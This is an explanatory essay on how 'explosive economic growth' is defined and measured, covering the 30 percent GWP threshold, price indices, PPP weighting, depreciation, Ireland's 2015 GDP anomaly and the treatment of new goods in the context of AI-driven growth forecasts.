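# Defining and measuring explosive economic growth

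## What the term refers to and the arithmetic it needs

Explosive economic growth means growth in world output at about ten times today's rate. Most writers on the subject define it as 30 percent a year or more. The world economy now grows by roughly 3 percent a year and at that pace takes more than twenty years to double. At 30 percent it would double in under three. World output has never grown that fast. Current interest in the idea comes mostly from the conjecture that artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to machines that do most human work and multiply much faster than human workers do, with output rising with their number. Saying what would have to happen for the conjecture to come true is harder than it looks, because economists and forecasters have used "explosive growth" for several different events.

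### What counts as output

Most definitions are based on gross world product (GWP), the value of all final goods and services produced worldwide in a year. It is the global counterpart of gross domestic product (GDP), which statistical agencies compile for each country.

GDP counts only final output. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $5. Total sales come to $8, but the village has only $5 worth of bread to eat, so statisticians count $5. Adding up what each business contributes on top of its purchases ($1, $1 and $3) gives the same answer. Wheat and flour are intermediate output, since the next business uses them up. Final output is what households consume, what governments buy, what firms invest in, and what a country exports, less what it imports. For the world as a whole, exports and imports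 cancel. The baker's oven is final output because it is an investment that outlasts the year's baking. Short definitions tend to omit the word "final". Steil's *Global Growth Tracker*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes GDP as the total value of goods and services produced in a country, which, read literally, would count the farmer's wheat three times.

Output also has to be adjusted for price changes. Nominal output values each year's goods at that year's prices, so it rises when prices rise even if nobody makes anything more. Real output uses a price index to remove those price changes. The International Monetary Fund's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* put world output at about $118 trillion for 2025 and $126 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates, a rise of almost 7 percent in dollars. The same table gives real growth of 2.6 percent on the same exchange-rate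 basis. In 2021, as economies reopened after the pandemic, the dollar value of world output rose by about 14 percent and real output by 6.5 percent. A growth threshold would therefore be much easier to reach in nominal dollars than in real terms, and a burst of inflation could reach it with no extra production. Writers on explosive growth nearly always mean real output.

Adding up countries' output requires converting rupees, euros and yuan into a common unit, using either market exchange rates or purchasing power parity (PPP). PPP is a set of conversion rates that adjusts for what money buys in each country, so a haircut in Delhi counts for about as much as the same haircut in Zurich. Poorer countries have lower prices for most things that do not cross borders, so PPP makes their economies look larger than market rates do. The IMF's total for world output in 2025 is $118 trillion at market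 rates and about $210 trillion at PPP.

The last distinction is between total output and output per person. Total output grows with both population and output per person. If population grows by 1 percent and output per person by 2 percent, the total grows by 1.01 × 1.02 − 1, or just over 3 percent. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, treats the two series separately. In the richest and most technically advanced countries, which economists call the frontier, GDP per person has grown at about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Total world output has accelerated over the past 10,000 years, and much of the argument about explosive growth is over which of these two records is the better guide to future growth. The gap between total and per-person growth is relatively smaller at very high growth rates. If population grows by 1 percent,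 a 30 percent rise in total output is a 28.7 percent rise in output per person.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the change in output over a period divided by output at the start of it. The usual period is a year. Growth compounds, since each year's increase applies to a base that already includes the earlier increases. An economy that starts at Y and grows at a rate g every year reaches Y × (1 + g)^t after t years. Setting (1 + g)^t equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

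T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is a fraction, so 3 percent is 0.03.

| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 23.4 years | 1.3 |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 15 percent | 5.0 years | 4.0 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 40 percent | 2.1 years | 28.9 |

People tend to misjudge the last column. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 3 percent a year and the other at 30 percent, the faster one is about ten times as large after a decade and more than a hundred times as large after two. Starting from the 2025 total of $118 trillion, ten years of growth would bring world output to about $159 trillion at 3 percent and more than $1,600 trillion at 30 percent, in constant prices.

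Some approximations that work well at ordinary growth rates fail at explosive ones. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a doubling time of 23.3 years at 3 percent, which is nearly exact, but 2.3 years at 30 percent, where the correct figure is 2.6. Treating instantaneous and annual growth rates as interchangeable causes a similar error. Growth models usually run in continuous time and use an instantaneous rate, as if the economy compounded at every moment. An instantaneous rate of 3 percent amounts to 3.05 percent over a full year, a negligible difference, but an instantaneous rate of 30 percent amounts to 35 percent. A 30 percent rate in a model may therefore mean noticeably faster growth than a 30 percent rate reported by a statistical agency.

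Quarterly and monthly growth also compounds, so growth of 30 percent a year is 6.8 percent a quarter or 2.2 percent a month, not the 7.5 and 2.5 percent that simple division gives. Growth of 6.8 percent in a single quarter is a pace of 30 percent a year, which is a weaker finding than a year in which output actually rose by 30 percent.

### Where the term came from

The economist Robin Hanson quantified the idea in 2001 by adding machine intelligence to a standard growth model. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) summarise his result in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. At first the machines are expensive and take over only the tasks where their advantage over people is greatest. As they get cheaper, they end up doing most jobs. Output grows at a familiar 4.3 percent a year before the change and at something like 40 percent after it, about the rate at which Hanson assumed computing capacity would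 improve. The doubling time falls from about sixteen years to about two.

The threshold now in common use came from an attempt to forecast AI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive and needed a definition that did not depend on how the AI worked internally. She defined it by its effect, as AI that drives GWP to grow at around 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the current rate. In her draft report, she estimated about a 50 percent chance of such AI by 2050 and about an 80 percent chance by 2100.

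Her colleague Tom Davidson thought those odds were high for an extraordinary claim and looked for a way to check them. If economists had strong reasons to expect growth of around 3 percent a year until 2100, then AI of the kind Cotra forecast could not arrive this century. Defining explosive growth in terms of GWP let him compare her forecast with theirs. Davidson's 2021 report, the usual reference for the term, defines it as GWP growth of more than 30 percent a year. He concluded that growth this fast by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that the same was true of stagnation.

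His definition differs slightly from Cotra's. A decade of growth at 25 percent a year would make the world economy more than nine times larger, which would count as transformative under her wording but would never meet his definition.

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu, two researchers at Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments and made the definition more precise. They describe explosive growth as an order of magnitude faster than is typical in today's frontier economies. They define it as growth that takes real GWP at least 30 percent above its previous peak, so that a rapid recovery from a disaster does not qualify. They also require that statistical agencies measure output at least as well as those in frontier economies do now, including how they account for new products. They call their definition consistent with Davidson's, and it is for ordinary growth, but a world that lost a third of its output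 and regained it in a year would meet only his.

Growth theorists also use the phrase in a second sense, which has no 30 percent threshold. In the survey by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2020) that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, explosive growth means that the growth rate itself rises without bound, or that output approaches infinity within a finite time. A steady 30 percent a year for a century would not be explosive in that sense, but growth of 4 percent today would be if the rate kept rising without bound. Readers of a theoretical paper should check which meaning it uses before comparing it with a forecast.

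### How fast the world economy grows now

"Ten times today's rate" depends on the figure used for today's rate, and official sources differ. The IMF's October 2026 forecast, as Khaleej Times reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), puts real global growth at 3.5 percent in 2025, 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), from June, gives 2.9 percent for 2025 and forecasts 2.5 percent for 2026.

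Some of the difference comes from the date of the forecast, but most of it comes from the weights. The World Bank's headline figure weights each country by its GDP at market exchange rates, while the IMF's uses PPP. The World Bank also publishes a PPP version, which puts world growth at 3.5 percent for 2025 and 2.9 percent for 2026. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) likewise has a second overview table that uses market exchange rate weights. PPP raises the average because it gives more weight to emerging and developing economies, which grew by 4.4 percent in 2025, compared with 1.8 percent for advanced economies. The World Bank growth rates imply that emerging and developing economies make up a little under half of the world economy at market rates and about two-thirds at PPP.

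"About 3 percent" is a fair summary of these figures for most purposes, but ten times the lowest is 25 percent and ten times the highest is 35 percent. That is one reason to define explosive growth with a fixed number and treat "ten times today's rate" as a rough description. The current rate also changes from year to year for reasons unrelated to long-run growth. The 2026 figure, for instance, reflects a war in the Middle East that has kept oil above $100 a barrel.

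Official forecasts are far below explosive growth. According to Khaleej Times, the IMF's more optimistic AI scenario, with faster adoption and more investment, adds a further 0.6 percent to world GDP by 2029. At 30 percent a year, the world economy would grow by that much in a little over a week.

### Why the wording matters

Whether growth counts as explosive can depend on how countries are weighted, even when people agree on everything that happened. Suppose the threshold is real GWP growth of 30 percent, and in one year advanced economies grow by 20 percent and emerging and developing economies by 36 percent. Anna weights countries by PPP, which puts two-thirds of the world economy in the faster group, and gets 30.7 percent. Ben uses market exchange rates, which put 45 percent in that group, and gets 27.2 percent. They disagree about whether growth was explosive, although they agree on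 the threshold, both growth rates, what every factory made, and every price. No further fact about that year could settle the question, because they differ only in how they combine the figures.

The example is deliberately mild, because Anna and Ben share a threshold, a price index and a time window. People in real disputes often share none of these. Anyone who writes a definition has to settle the following points, roughly in this order because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Anyone who compares two forecasts has to check that both forecasters settled them the same way.

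1. Which measure of output to use, whether total or per person, and with what weights across countries.
2. How to take out price changes when some prices are collapsing and many goods are new.
3. Whether to count output that AI systems use, or that goes only into building more of them.
4. How high to set the threshold.
5. How many years the growth must last, and whether a rebound from a slump counts.
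6. Whether a one-off jump to a higher level of output is enough, or the growth rate has to stay high.
7. Whether growth must follow a particular curve, such as one on which the percentage rate itself keeps rising.
8. What weight to give other evidence, such as energy use, computing capacity or market prices, when GDP figures arrive late or look doubtful.
9. Which data source, on which date, decides the matter.

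## Choosing the output measure

In 2015, Ireland's GDP grew by 26.3 percent after inflation, not far short of the usual threshold for explosive growth. In the same year household spending rose by 4.5 percent and employment by 2.6 percent, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016). The statistics office had followed the international rules for compiling GDP, but the figure did not mean that Irish people had a quarter more to live on. Claims about explosive growth can be wrong in the same way if they treat GDP growth as an equal rise in what people have to live on.

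### One country or the world

In 2015, a small number of multinational companies moved about €300 billion worth of intellectual property, including patents, into their Irish subsidiaries. Low corporate tax rates were a large part of the reason, according to the OECD's *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016).

According to the Central Statistics Office's *NIE 2016 Frequently Asked Questions*, GDP rose because of how the companies made and sold their products. Bringing in the patents added nothing to GDP by itself. Suppose an Irish company sells a medicine abroad for €100. It pays a factory in another country €20 to make it, including materials, and pays a sister company in a third country €60 to use the patent. Ireland's GDP includes the remaining €20. If the group moves the patent to Ireland, the €60 payment stops and Ireland's GDP includes €80. The same factory still makes the same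 pills, and the country that used to hold the patent loses €60 of GDP, so the world total is still €100.

A very large volume of payments of this kind dropped out of the Irish accounts. The country's trade surplus in goods and services rose from €35 billion to €80 billion in a year. The statistics office had earlier estimated 2015 GDP growth at about 7 percent, and it raised that estimate to more than 25 percent. Khder et al. (2020) point out that it made no similar upward revision to employment or physical capital.

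A measure of world output would have shown almost none of this, provided the countries that lost the patents had been recording the income from them. The main reason to prefer a world measure is that a single country can grow very fast by attracting activity that would otherwise have taken place elsewhere.

Physical activity can also move between countries. A small country that attracted a large share of the world's new data centres might reach 30 percent growth for a year or two while the world economy grew at its normal rate. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, warn that it is already hard to assign a data centre's investment and production to a particular country, since companies spread the infrastructure for one AI service across several countries. Khaleej Times reported in October 2026 that the IMF expected AI investment to support American growth, but that the large share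 of imported equipment would offset the boost. Part of the gain shows up in the GDP of the countries that make the hardware, such as South Korea and Malaysia.

Gross world product (GWP) could pass the threshold while most countries barely grew. Growth is already concentrated. The IMF counted 32 countries that together account for 95 percent of global growth, down from 54 in April. So a forecast of explosive GWP growth is a poor guide to growth in any particular country.

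### Ireland's modified national income

After the 2015 figures came out, the Irish statistics office convened a group of experts to find measures that better describe the domestic economy. The group's main proposal was modified gross national income (GNI*).

Gross national income (GNI) starts from GDP and takes out income that goes to foreigners, mainly the profits of foreign-owned companies. This did not remove most of the distortion, because patents lose value over time and accountants deduct that loss from profits. The foreign-owned companies had €300 billion of extra assets to write down, which lowered their recorded profits, so less foreign income was taken out and GNI rose too. GNI* also deducts the depreciation of intellectual property and leased aircraft, and the profits of companies that have moved their legal home to Ireland.

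| € billion, current prices | 2014 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 194.5 | 262.0 | +34.7 percent |
| GNI | 165.9 | 207.2 | +24.9 percent |
| GNI* | 154.5 | 172.9 | +11.9 percent |

These figures include price changes, which is one reason GDP growth is higher here than the 26.3 percent above. The largest deduction is for depreciation of imported intellectual property, which rose from €0.8 billion to €25 billion in one year. The choice of measure also matters for policy. In 2015, Irish government debt was 77 percent of GDP but 117 percent of GNI*.

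The gap persisted in 2025, when GDP grew by 8.0 percent and GNI* by 4.7 percent, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025* (2026). Quarterly GDP is more erratic. The Irish Times' *GDP continues to rise, but pace of economic growth begins to slow* (2026) reports that Irish GDP fell by 7 percent in the first quarter of 2026, then rose by 10.2 percent in the second and 5.9 percent in the third. Four consecutive quarters of 10.2 percent growth would raise GDP by 47 percent in a year. Modified domestic demand, which measures spending in Ireland but excludes most of the multinationals' asset purchases, rose by 0.5 percent in the third quarter.

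GNI* corrects a problem in Ireland's national accounts, and a world version is unnecessary. When the total includes every country, no profits go to foreigners. World GDP would still include depreciation, however, which could matter a great deal in an economy with many computer chips, because chips lose value quickly.

### Total output or output per person

For a single country, total and per-person growth can differ greatly because of migration. If immigration raises a country's population by 5 percent and output also rises by 5 percent, the economy is bigger but the average person is no better off. For the world as a whole, the two measures nearly agree at explosive rates, unless one counts AI systems as part of the population, which a later section discusses.

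The choice of output measure affects how to interpret the evidence more than it affects the threshold. Economists often split GWP growth into growth in output per person at the frontier, catch-up growth in poorer countries, and population growth. A forecast of one component leaves out the others. In the survey that Davidson reviewed, for example, the experts expected output per person to grow by an average of 2.1 percent a year until 2100, and all of them thought it at least 90 percent likely that the average would be below 5 percent. Comparing these forecasts with a GWP threshold requires adding population growth. Even a low average for the rest of the century could include a few years of very fast growth.

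Davidson prefers total output partly because the long historical GWP series is the strongest argument for explosive growth. Readers should be a little cautious about this reason, since rising population accounts for part of the acceleration in the series. He finds that growth in output per person also sped up over the long run in places including the United States, England and France. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the choice of measure, though it is less striking per person.

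### Market exchange rates or purchasing power

The IMF's latest headline forecast for 2026 is 3.1 percent, using PPP weights, while the World Bank forecasts 2.5 percent at market exchange rates. These forecasts also differ in date and author, so the IMF's April forecasts better isolate the effect of the weights. As summarised by the Indian broker JM Financial Services, they give 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.2 percent for 2027 with PPP weights, and 2.6 percent for both years at market rates. The weights alone therefore make a difference of about half a percentage point.

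At explosive rates, the gap between world growth at market rates and at PPP could be much wider, and which was higher would depend on where the growth happened. Suppose AI raised growth to 60 percent in advanced economies, which have most of the chips and capital, and left everyone else at 3 percent. Under the IMF's grouping of countries, advanced economies produce a little under 60 percent of world output at market rates and about 40 percent at PPP. World growth would then be about 37 percent at market rates and 26 percent at PPP. PPP gives the higher figure when poorer countries grow faster, as in the earlier example of Anna and Ben.

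Market exchange rates suit questions about what a country can buy from others, such as oil, chips or weapons, because it has to pay world prices for them. PPP suits questions about how much people's money buys at home. Because statisticians apply one PPP conversion rate to everything a country produces, world output at PPP can change when companies shift income between countries, as they have with Ireland. If a company moved its patent income from Switzerland to India, for example, world output at PPP would rise even though nobody had made anything more.

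### Gross or net of depreciation

GDP is a gross measure because it doesn't subtract depreciation, the value that buildings, machines and other assets lose each year through wear or obsolescence. Net output is GDP minus depreciation. In most economies the two grow at similar rates, so people rarely specify which one they mean. But a rapid build-up of short-lived equipment can make GDP grow faster than net output.

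In a simple example, an economy produces 100 a year and uses 15 of it to replace worn-out buildings and machines, leaving 85. It starts to buy AI chips, which begin work the year after purchase. A quarter of the chip stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Each 1.00 of chips adds 0.35 a year to gross output, of which 0.25 only covers this loss and 0.10 is a net gain. Prices and the rest of the economy stay the same.

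| Year | Chips in use | Gross output | Depreciation | Net output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| 1 | 20 | 107 | 20 | 87 |
| 2 | 40 | 114 | 25 | 89 |
| 3 | 60 | 121 | 30 | 91 |
| 4 | 80 | 128 | 35 | 93 |

After four years, gross output is up by 28 percent and net output by about 9 percent. Much of the extra production is chips that replace other chips.

Growth in this example is well below explosive. To reach 30 percent in one year, the chips would have to earn much more, which would also narrow the gap between gross and net growth. Suppose the economy put half its output into chips in year 0, and each 1.00 of chips added 0.60 a year to gross output. Gross output would rise from 100 to 130, just reaching the threshold. Depreciation would rise from 15 to 27.5, so net output would rise from 85 to 102.5, an increase of 21 percent. That year would count as explosive if growth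 were measured by gross output but not by net output, and most definitions don't specify which to use.

Gross output grows faster than net output only while depreciation takes a growing share of output. If chips settled at a constant share of the economy, the two would grow at the same rate from then on. The choice of measure therefore matters most in the early years of a boom, when people would be arguing about whether explosive growth had begun.

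In Ireland in 2015, GDP rose by €67 billion at current prices, but net national income rose by only €14 billion. That was a 10.3 percent increase, less than a third of the percentage rise in GDP. The rest of the GDP increase was matched by a €27 billion rise in depreciation, which nearly doubled from €30 billion to €57 billion, and a €26 billion rise in income paid abroad.

Net output is closer to what most people care about, but nearly everyone uses the gross figure, partly because nobody observes depreciation directly. Statisticians estimate it from assumptions about how long assets last, and Coyle and Poquiz list depreciation among the unsolved problems in measuring AI assets. If the statisticians in the example assumed that chips last six years, they would put the rise in net output at 17 percent instead of 9, while the rise in gross output would still be 28 percent. Gross output is the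 safer choice for a forecast that someone has to settle later, and a net figure alongside it is a useful check.

### Production or household consumption

An economy can produce far more without households getting more. In the first chip example, households and governments have 85 to use before the boom. In year 0 the economy spends 20 on its first chips, which leaves them 65. By year 3 it spends 35 to replace old chips and add new ones, which leaves them 71. Gross output has risen by 21 percent since the boom began, but people are consuming less than they did before it. The investment may raise consumption later, but anyone who expected explosive growth to make people rich quickly would be disappointed.

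Household consumption is a poor substitute for output in the main definition, though, because a government or company could use a huge increase in production for weapons, research or more data centres. That would transform the world even if households consumed little of the extra output.

Consumption figures also miss services that people do not pay for. Coyle and Poquiz note that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users. Most of the others used ChatGPT for free, and the national accounts do not include that use in household consumption. Statisticians could value it by the cost of providing the service, by the price of the paid version, or by experiments that ask people what they would accept to give it up. These methods could produce widely different values, so a definition that relies on consumption should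 state how it treats free services.

### Output or productivity

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked, and total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Both measures have the problems above because output is the numerator in each. In Ireland, for example, real GDP per worker rose by 23 percent in 2015.

Many arguments for explosive growth are about how AI could speed up research and so raise productivity. They rest on the assumption that output would follow. The economist Dietrich Vollrath challenged that assumption when he reviewed Davidson's report. If AI could replace people in every task, he put the chance of explosive growth at about zero for GWP and perhaps 20 percent for productivity.

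One of his two reasons for separating them is that richer people choose to work less. If productivity rose by 30 percent a year and only a third of that reached wages, real wages would double about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would earn four times as much by 35 and could retire, or work 15 hours a week. If people cut the labour and capital they supplied by 23 percent in the same year that productivity rose by 30 percent, output would not grow (1.30 × 0.77 ≈ 1.00). People would be much better off, but the gain would be in free time, which GDP leaves out.

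His other reason is that people shift their spending towards products whose productivity grows slowly, which pulls average growth down towards the rate for those products. Suppose productivity grows by 50 percent a year in making good A and by 10 percent in making good B, and people spend equally on both. Average growth is then 30 percent. But A keeps getting cheaper and people only want so much of it, so they spend a growing share of their money on B. When A is down to a fifth of spending, average growth is 18 percent, and when it is down to a twentieth, 12 percent. Vollrath's example was refrigerators. Factories have become very good at making them, but people haven't responded by buying many more. They spend more on things like holidays and surgery, where productivity rises more slowly.

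The argument about working hours is weaker in the scenario Davidson had in mind. If machines did all the work, people could stop working and output would keep growing with the number of machines. Vollrath accepted that this might eventually happen but replied that people might also stop wanting more machines, and wondered how many robot servants one family could use.

The demand argument is harder to answer, and Davidson had several replies. Average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American average, so raising everyone to that level would multiply world output by six. That would allow nearly seven years of growth at 30 percent a year before anyone needed a new kind of product. Countries competing for military power might also keep buying more weapons as they got cheaper. Vollrath agreed that global poverty was a good counterargument, and that people might never have enough health.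 He thought fast growth would soon make everyone rich enough for demand to slow it again, though he allowed that this might be a century away. He made these concessions after giving his estimate, and they make "about zero" look too low for a single year of fast GWP growth. They do less to weaken his doubts about explosive growth that lasts for decades.

Output can grow explosively without any growth in total factor productivity, which is the output produced from a given amount of inputs. If robots could build more robots and their number rose by 30 percent a year, output could rise at about the same rate even if the robots never became more productive. Anyone who says that AI will cause explosive growth should therefore say whether they mean growth in output or in total factor productivity.

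### Matching the measure to the question

The table assumes that price changes have already been taken out, which the next section explains how to do.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| World output at market exchange rates | How much more is the world producing, valuing each country's output at what its currency buys abroad? |
| World output at PPP | How much more is the world producing, valuing similar goods alike wherever people buy them? |
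| World output per person | How much more is the world producing for each human being? |
| One country's GDP | How much production do the accounting rules assign to that country? |
| National income (in Ireland, GNI*) | How much income does that production bring to the country's own residents? |
| Net output | How much is left after replacing what wore out? |
| Household consumption | How much more are people buying for their own use? |
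| Labour productivity | How much does an hour of human work produce? |
| Total factor productivity | How much does the economy produce from a given amount of labour and capital? |

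## Adjusting for falling prices and new goods

*A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000) reports that the US economy grew by 4.5 percent in 1998 with output valued at 1995 prices, and by 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. The goods and services produced were the same in both calculations, but computers had become far cheaper since 1970, so the computers made in 1998 counted for much more at 1970 prices. By the usual threshold of 30 percent, growth that year was explosive at 1970 prices but not at 1995 prices. Any definition of explosive growth in real terms must therefore specify how to adjust for price changes.

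### Growth at the prices of a base year

Statisticians can't add bags of potato chips to computers, so they add up the goods' values. Traditionally, they multiply each year's quantities by the prices from a single base year and compare the totals.

In 1995, Steindel's *Chain-weighting* explained the problem with valuing output at a single base year's prices, just before the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, abandoned the method. In its example, an economy makes 10,000 bags of potato chips at $2 each and one computer at $10,000 in 1977. In 1982 it makes 11,000 bags at $2.50 each and two computers at $5,000 each. Output grows 40 percent at 1977 prices, from $30,000 to $42,000, but 25 percent at 1982 prices, from $30,000 to $37,500.

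The gap between growth measured at initial prices and at final prices widens with time. In the example, the number of computers doubles every five years while their price halves. Growth from 1977 to 1992 is 253 percent at 1977 prices and 53 percent at 1992 prices, because a computer is worth 5,000 bags of chips in 1977 and about 360 in 1992.

People buy more of whatever has become cheaper, so the goods whose output grows fastest tend to be the ones that old prices overvalue. As BEA acknowledged in 1995, a fixed set of prices therefore overstates growth after the base year and understates it before. Economists call this substitution bias. BEA used to limit it by moving the base year forward every few years, but each move revised past growth rates. The move from 1982 to 1987 prices cut measured average growth for 1982–88 by 0.3 percentage points.

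Steindel also imagined a factory that in 1995 switches from making widgets to making computers by turning a knob. Both products take the same materials and labour and sell for the same price that year. The switch would raise real GDP measured at 1987 prices, because computers cost more than widgets in 1987, even though nothing of substance had changed.

### Chain-weighting

The method that replaced it uses prices only from the two years it compares. Write p₀ and q₀ for each good's price and quantity in the first year, p₁ and q₁ for the second, and Σ for the sum over all goods. Statisticians compute growth twice:

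L = Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀ (at the first year's prices, a Laspeyres index)

P = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀ (at the second year's prices, a Paasche index)

They then take the geometric average, F = √(L × P), which economists call the Fisher index. In the potato chip example, F = √(1.40 × 1.25) = 1.323, or growth of 32.3 percent. To get growth over a longer period, they multiply the yearly results together. BEA switched in 1996, and Canada, Australia and Britain followed within a few years. The reference year now sets only the units in which the agency reports the level of GDP and has no effect on growth.

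A simpler formula, the Törnqvist index, gives nearly the same answer in ordinary times. It multiplies the logarithm of each good's growth factor by the good's share of spending, averaged over the two years, and adds up the results. This formula shows most clearly that chain-weighting counts each good's growth in proportion to what people currently spend on it.

A drawback of the new method is that the parts no longer add up to the whole. In Whelan's example, subtracting real computer output from real US GDP makes it seem that the rest of the economy grew by only 2.1 percent a year in 1996–98, against 3.8 percent for the total. But computers had a much smaller effect on chained GDP than their real output in 1992 dollars suggests, so the subtraction understates growth in the rest of the economy. Subtracting real AI output from real GDP would cause the same error on a larger scale.

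### Why soaring output can add so little

Suppose people spend 10 percent of their money on one good. Every year its output doubles and its price falls by three-quarters, so spending on it halves. Nothing else in the economy changes.

| Year | Output of the good | Price | Share of spending | GDP growth at year 0 prices | Chain-weighted GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 10.0 percent | | |
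| 1 | 2 | 0.250 | 5.3 percent | 10 percent | 6.3 percent |
| 2 | 4 | 0.063 | 2.7 percent | 18 percent | 3.3 percent |
| 3 | 8 | 0.016 | 1.4 percent | 31 percent | 1.7 percent |
| 4 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.7 percent | 47 percent | 0.9 percent |

Growth measured at year 0 prices accelerates and passes 30 percent in the third year. Chain-weighted growth falls towards zero over the same four years, even though output of the good doubles each year.

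Some AI forecasters have concluded that real GDP mostly measures the goods that technology has changed least. On this view, the smoothness of past GDP growth is almost no evidence about whether AI progress will be smooth. Even after a huge jump in AI, some goods, such as old master paintings, would remain expensive, and spending on them would dominate GDP.

The argument is strongest for a series valued at recent prices. In the table, total growth over the four years is only 0.7 percent at year 4 prices, against 150 percent at year 0 prices. The United States and most other rich countries now use chain-weighting, which counts the good at the share it had while it was growing and gives 12.6 percent. Most of that growth comes in the early years. Defenders of chain-weighting say the later gains should count for little, because one more unit of something nearly free is worth nearly nothing to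 the buyer. That seems right for small changes. But a weaker version of the argument still holds, because once the price has collapsed, even enormous further gains barely raise the total.

### New goods

A chained index needs a price for each good in both of the periods it compares, and a new good has no price in the period before it went on sale. Statisticians can include the good's growth from then on, but they miss what people gained from its arrival. This missed gain is small if the first units are so expensive that hardly anyone buys them, and largest for goods that are free from the start, as a lot of software is. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) treats the problem as fixable, since the surveys that can measure the value of free services can do the same for new products.

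New goods also affect growth through spending shares. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) shows that a constant flow of new goods can produce steady exponential growth in measured GDP while the quantity, quality and variety of goods all grow more slowly than exponentially. This result requires that new goods keep arriving, that each good's quality-adjusted price fall relative to those of newer goods as it ages, and that very old goods take only a limited share of spending.

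Suppose that at any time one new product takes 10 percent of spending. The quantity sold grows by 35 percent a year, and its price falls enough to keep that share constant. Output of everything else stays the same. Measured growth is then about 3 percent a year (0.10 × ln 1.35 = 0.030). After ten years people have as much of the product as they want, its price keeps falling until its share of spending is negligible, and another new product takes its place. After a century, measured output is about twenty times as large, while consumers have ten new products and the same amount of everything they had at the start.

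The same arithmetic works at explosive rates, so GDP can grow explosively even if the output of some goods doesn't. If half of all spending always went to new products whose sales were growing by 69 percent a year, measured growth would be 30 percent even if sales of every other good stayed constant.

Horii doesn't think such growth is an illusion. He compares it with the extra money that would make people as well off as the new goods do. Nobody could buy modern medicine two centuries ago at any price, so if someone would refuse to go back to that time with any budget, the gain measured this way is infinite. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) makes a similar point with the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836. In Horii's model, measured GDP tends to understate the gains from new goods.

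### Prosperity without explosive GDP, and the reverse

Philip Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, constructed a case in which full automation ends up slowing GDP growth (*The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, 2025). There are two goods, and everyone has the same tastes. Each time people's quantity of good 1 doubles, an extra unit of it is worth half as much to them, while an extra unit of good 2 is always worth the same. The growth rates are instantaneous.

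At first only good 1 exists. Its output grows by 2 percent a year, and so does GDP. Once each person has one unit of it, a breakthrough fully automates its production and makes good 2 possible. For the next fourteen years, productivity in both goods grows by 30 percent a year. People already have as much of good 1 as they want at the going price, so they put all the extra capacity into good 2. At the end, each person has 1 unit of good 1 and 66 units of good 2, and the two goods have the same price.

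From then on, productivity in good 1 grows by 100 percent a year, and productivity in good 2 stops growing. The price of good 1 falls as fast as its output rises, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP therefore grows by 100/67 percent, or about 1.5 percent, a year, which is less than before automation. If nobody had invented good 2, GDP would have been growing by 100 percent a year, but people would have been much worse off.

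The example proves that the two can diverge, but it is weaker evidence that explosive growth would go unrecorded. In it, GDP grows by 30 percent or more a year for fourteen years before slowing, which would meet nearly every definition of explosive growth. The slowdown also depends on progress in good 2 stopping just when that good dominates spending. Vollrath's point about refrigerators and holidays describes the same effect without the automation. Spending shifts towards whatever improves slowly, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Trammell adds that this can happen even after machines do all the work, because they keep inventing new goods that are still scarce.

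His August 2026 essay generalises the point. Real GDP would be a sound measure of prosperity if everyone had the same tastes and divided their budget in the same proportions however rich they were. But budget shares change with income, and a billionaire spends a smaller share on food than someone who is starving. As a result, measured growth depends on the order in which things happen. Suppose the quantity sold of some good doubles in a year when it takes 10 percent of spending, then halves a few years later when it takes 1 percent. Quantities are back where they started, but a Törnqvist index has risen by 6 percent.

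New goods can make people better off while lowering GDP growth. Trammell imagines an economy that makes only food, with output growing by 5 percent a year, until someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1 percent a year. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their income on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. They still have as much food as they would have had without the quartets, and they have music too. A government that banned the quartets would raise GDP growth but make everyone worse off.

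In his most extreme model, output of every good becomes infinite at some date, yet GDP growth never changes. Goods become free one after another, good n at time n. As a good nears that date, its output grows faster and its share of spending shrinks. Half a year before a good becomes free, its output is growing at 289 percent a year and its weight in spending is 1.39 times the average. Four days before, its output is growing at more than 2,000 percent a year, but its weight is 0.20 times the average. For every good that is not yet free, growth times relative weight is 400 percent, so GDP grows at a constant 400 percent a year. The unit of time is arbitrary. If goods became free a century apart instead of a year apart, GDP would grow at 4 percent a year, and the GDP series would look normal.

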